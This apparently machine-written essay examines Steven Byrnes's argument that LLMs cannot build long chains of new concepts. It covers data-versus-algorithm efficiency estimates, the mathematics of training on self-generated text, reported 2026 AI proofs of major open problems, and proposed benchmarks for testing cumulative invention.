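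The commenter's best example was Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter attributed this to undisclosed algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection contained 20 times as much text from books, so data could explain the difference equally well.

A later experiment supports Byrnes on this point. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training method and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. The newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and the newest methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the experiment could have missed methods that help only at larger scale. It also left out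 the labs' private methods.

| Estimate | What it counts | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The learning algorithm, since 2018 | At most about 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, in small models | About 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a given level of ability | About sixfold |
| MIRI | Cost of catching up with an earlier model | 16- to 60-fold |

These numbers disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for gains that include better data. The distinction between data and training methods matters to a forecaster because better text data keeps LLMs ahead but would do little for a brain-like rival that learned by itself. A better general-purpose training method might help both.

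Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If a lab's compute followed that trend, its yearly efficiency gain from better methods would have to be 2.4 times as large as before to make up the difference.

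### The claim Byrnes makes now

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would plateau. He withdrew the word in early 2026 because it implied that they would stop improving at everything. He compared them to chess programs, which keep getting better at chess even though nobody expects them to start companies. He said he was somewhat surprised by how capable LLMs had become. He now claims that they will stay weaker than people at certain things, especially inventing concepts, building further concepts on those, and so on for years.

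His reason is that what an LLM learned in training is in its parameters, but what it has worked out since is only in the text in front of it. He grants that an LLM might come up with a concept as original as the scheme, which transformed algebraic geometry around 1960. But he doubts that it could then play with the concept for months and develop a whole field from it, because the field would have to fit into its notes. People don't have this limit, because what they learn changes their brains. He thinks this applies to ordinary work too. Someone who packs groceries every day gradually gets a feel for what fits where, without writing any of it down.

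To illustrate the claim, Byrnes imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people. Humanity was in much the same position in 3000 BC and went on to invent modern science and a global economy, but he thinks the LLMs would not.

One critic replied that no human did that either, because people die and each generation teaches the next. The critic argued that LLMs could do the same if a million copies of one model each worked for a week and the developer used their experience to pretrain its successor. Byrnes answered that a model trained on its own conclusions would make mistakes, learn them as facts, and make worse ones as a result.

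The mathematics supports him when nothing filters the output. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to a text x. If it trains on a large sample of its own writing, the average push on its parameters is

Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = 0

where ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in the parameters. The sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to one. The model learns nothing on average, since it already predicts its own writing as well as possible.

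This changes if a checker removes the wrong answers before training. The remaining sample then differs from what the model would normally write, and training moves the model towards the right answers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code works this way. In the sealed box, experiments in the virtual world could do this checking for some questions. The objection therefore seems strongest for subjects where mistakes can go unnoticed for years, such as strategy or much of philosophy, and weakest for mathematics.

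### What the mathematical results are evidence of

In 2025, Byrnes argued that LLMs could not go beyond existing human knowledge. Mathematical results from the following year contradict that. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question that had been open since the 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared in November.

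The last result casts doubt on a prediction in Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, that LLMs will be no more important in finding their successor than earlier research tools such as software libraries and search engines. Now that AI has solved problems of this difficulty, it is harder to believe that it would help so little with a search for learning algorithms. If LLMs found the successor, the labs that run the most of them would probably have it first. The essay's argument that a simple core of intelligence could have escaped notice still works. A problem such as the Riemann hypothesis can resist a large prize and decades of effort and still have an elegant solution, so the failure to find a better learning algorithm is weak evidence that none exists.

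The results are weaker evidence about his revised claim. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. That comes to

10,000 × 88 hours = 880,000 hours

or 100 years of continuous work by one agent. But it all fitted into less than four days, and agents that work side by side can't build on results that the others haven't reached yet. A search that wide could find a difficult proof without any long sequence of new concepts.

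The origin of the main idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a person's plan, which is still extraordinary but involves less invention.

OpenAI's October 6 release is better evidence of how broad the ability is, because it covered many more problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That is far too many to attribute to a lucky choice of problem, but people had already found and written down each question. Work on elliptic curves shows that progress can also come without new ideas. Quanta Magazine's *Race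 to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes AI-assisted searches that raised the long-standing record rank from 29 to 32 with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

Suppose someone in 2025 had thought there was a 50% chance that Byrnes's limit was real. They might have given LLMs a 15% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 if the limit was real, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The solution would then have lowered their belief in the limit to 33%. Under the older and stronger claim, that LLMs can't produce anything beyond human knowledge, the chance of a solution would have been close to zero instead of 15%, so the solution would have left little belief in that claim.

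### A test of invention

ARC Prize plans to test invention in its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4. Invention is the right ability to measure, but a low score at launch would be weak evidence of a permanent limit. On ARC-AGI-3, the best LLM scored 0.50% in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with OpenAI's own harness.

A high score might not refute Byrnes either, because he accepts that an LLM can invent one thing in an afternoon. To bear on his claim, a test would have to run for weeks and require each invention to build on the ones before it. The test could measure the longest chain of new concepts in which each depends on the previous one. To check that the dependence is real, one could delete a concept from the agents' notes and see whether the later results become much harder to obtain.

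The informative measurement is how the chain of concepts grows over time. Suppose agents produce a chain of five concepts in a week. If they reach about 50 in ten weeks, they are accumulating knowledge. If they reach six and then keep repeating themselves, they have reached the limit Byrnes describes, however many agents there are. People should take the same test, since a team of strangers might not get to 50 either.

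| Test | Result that would count against Byrnes | Result that would count in his favour |
|---|---|---|
| A months-long version of an invention test | The chain of concepts keeps growing, without help from people | The chain stops growing, even with more agents and better notes |
| Mathematics | Agents found a new field, and mathematicians adopt its concepts | Years of further proofs, all of them answers to questions that people posed |
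| Subjects with no automatic checker | Each generation of models learns from the last and makes fewer mistakes | Mistakes build up unless people correct them |
| Business | An AI starts a company and takes it to $1 billion a year by itself | AI companies keep needing people to set their direction |

The business test, from *Foom & Doom 1*, is the hardest to dispute and the slowest. A company can fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, so one success would be far more informative than several failures.

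The table omits pretraining loss because loss can't settle whether progress has stalled. An LLM could get steadily better at predicting text and still be unable to develop a field from its own notes. None of the usual measures would show a stall, but a rival that could develop a field this way could overtake it.

The two sides also need to agree in advance on what counts as an LLM. Byrnes says that open-ended learning would require a system whose parameters keep changing as it gains good new knowledge, and that an LLM changed to do this would become stranger and more ruthless. If a lab built such a system and it passed every test in the table, his critics would say that LLMs had no such limit, and he could say that the next kind of AI had arrived. A reasonable rule would be to classify the system by how its parameters change. If it learns from its work by the same next-token prediction and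 reinforcement learning that labs use today, it is an LLM and Byrnes was wrong about the limit. If it needs a learning algorithm that labs don't yet have, he was right, even if the system began as an LLM and is still called one.
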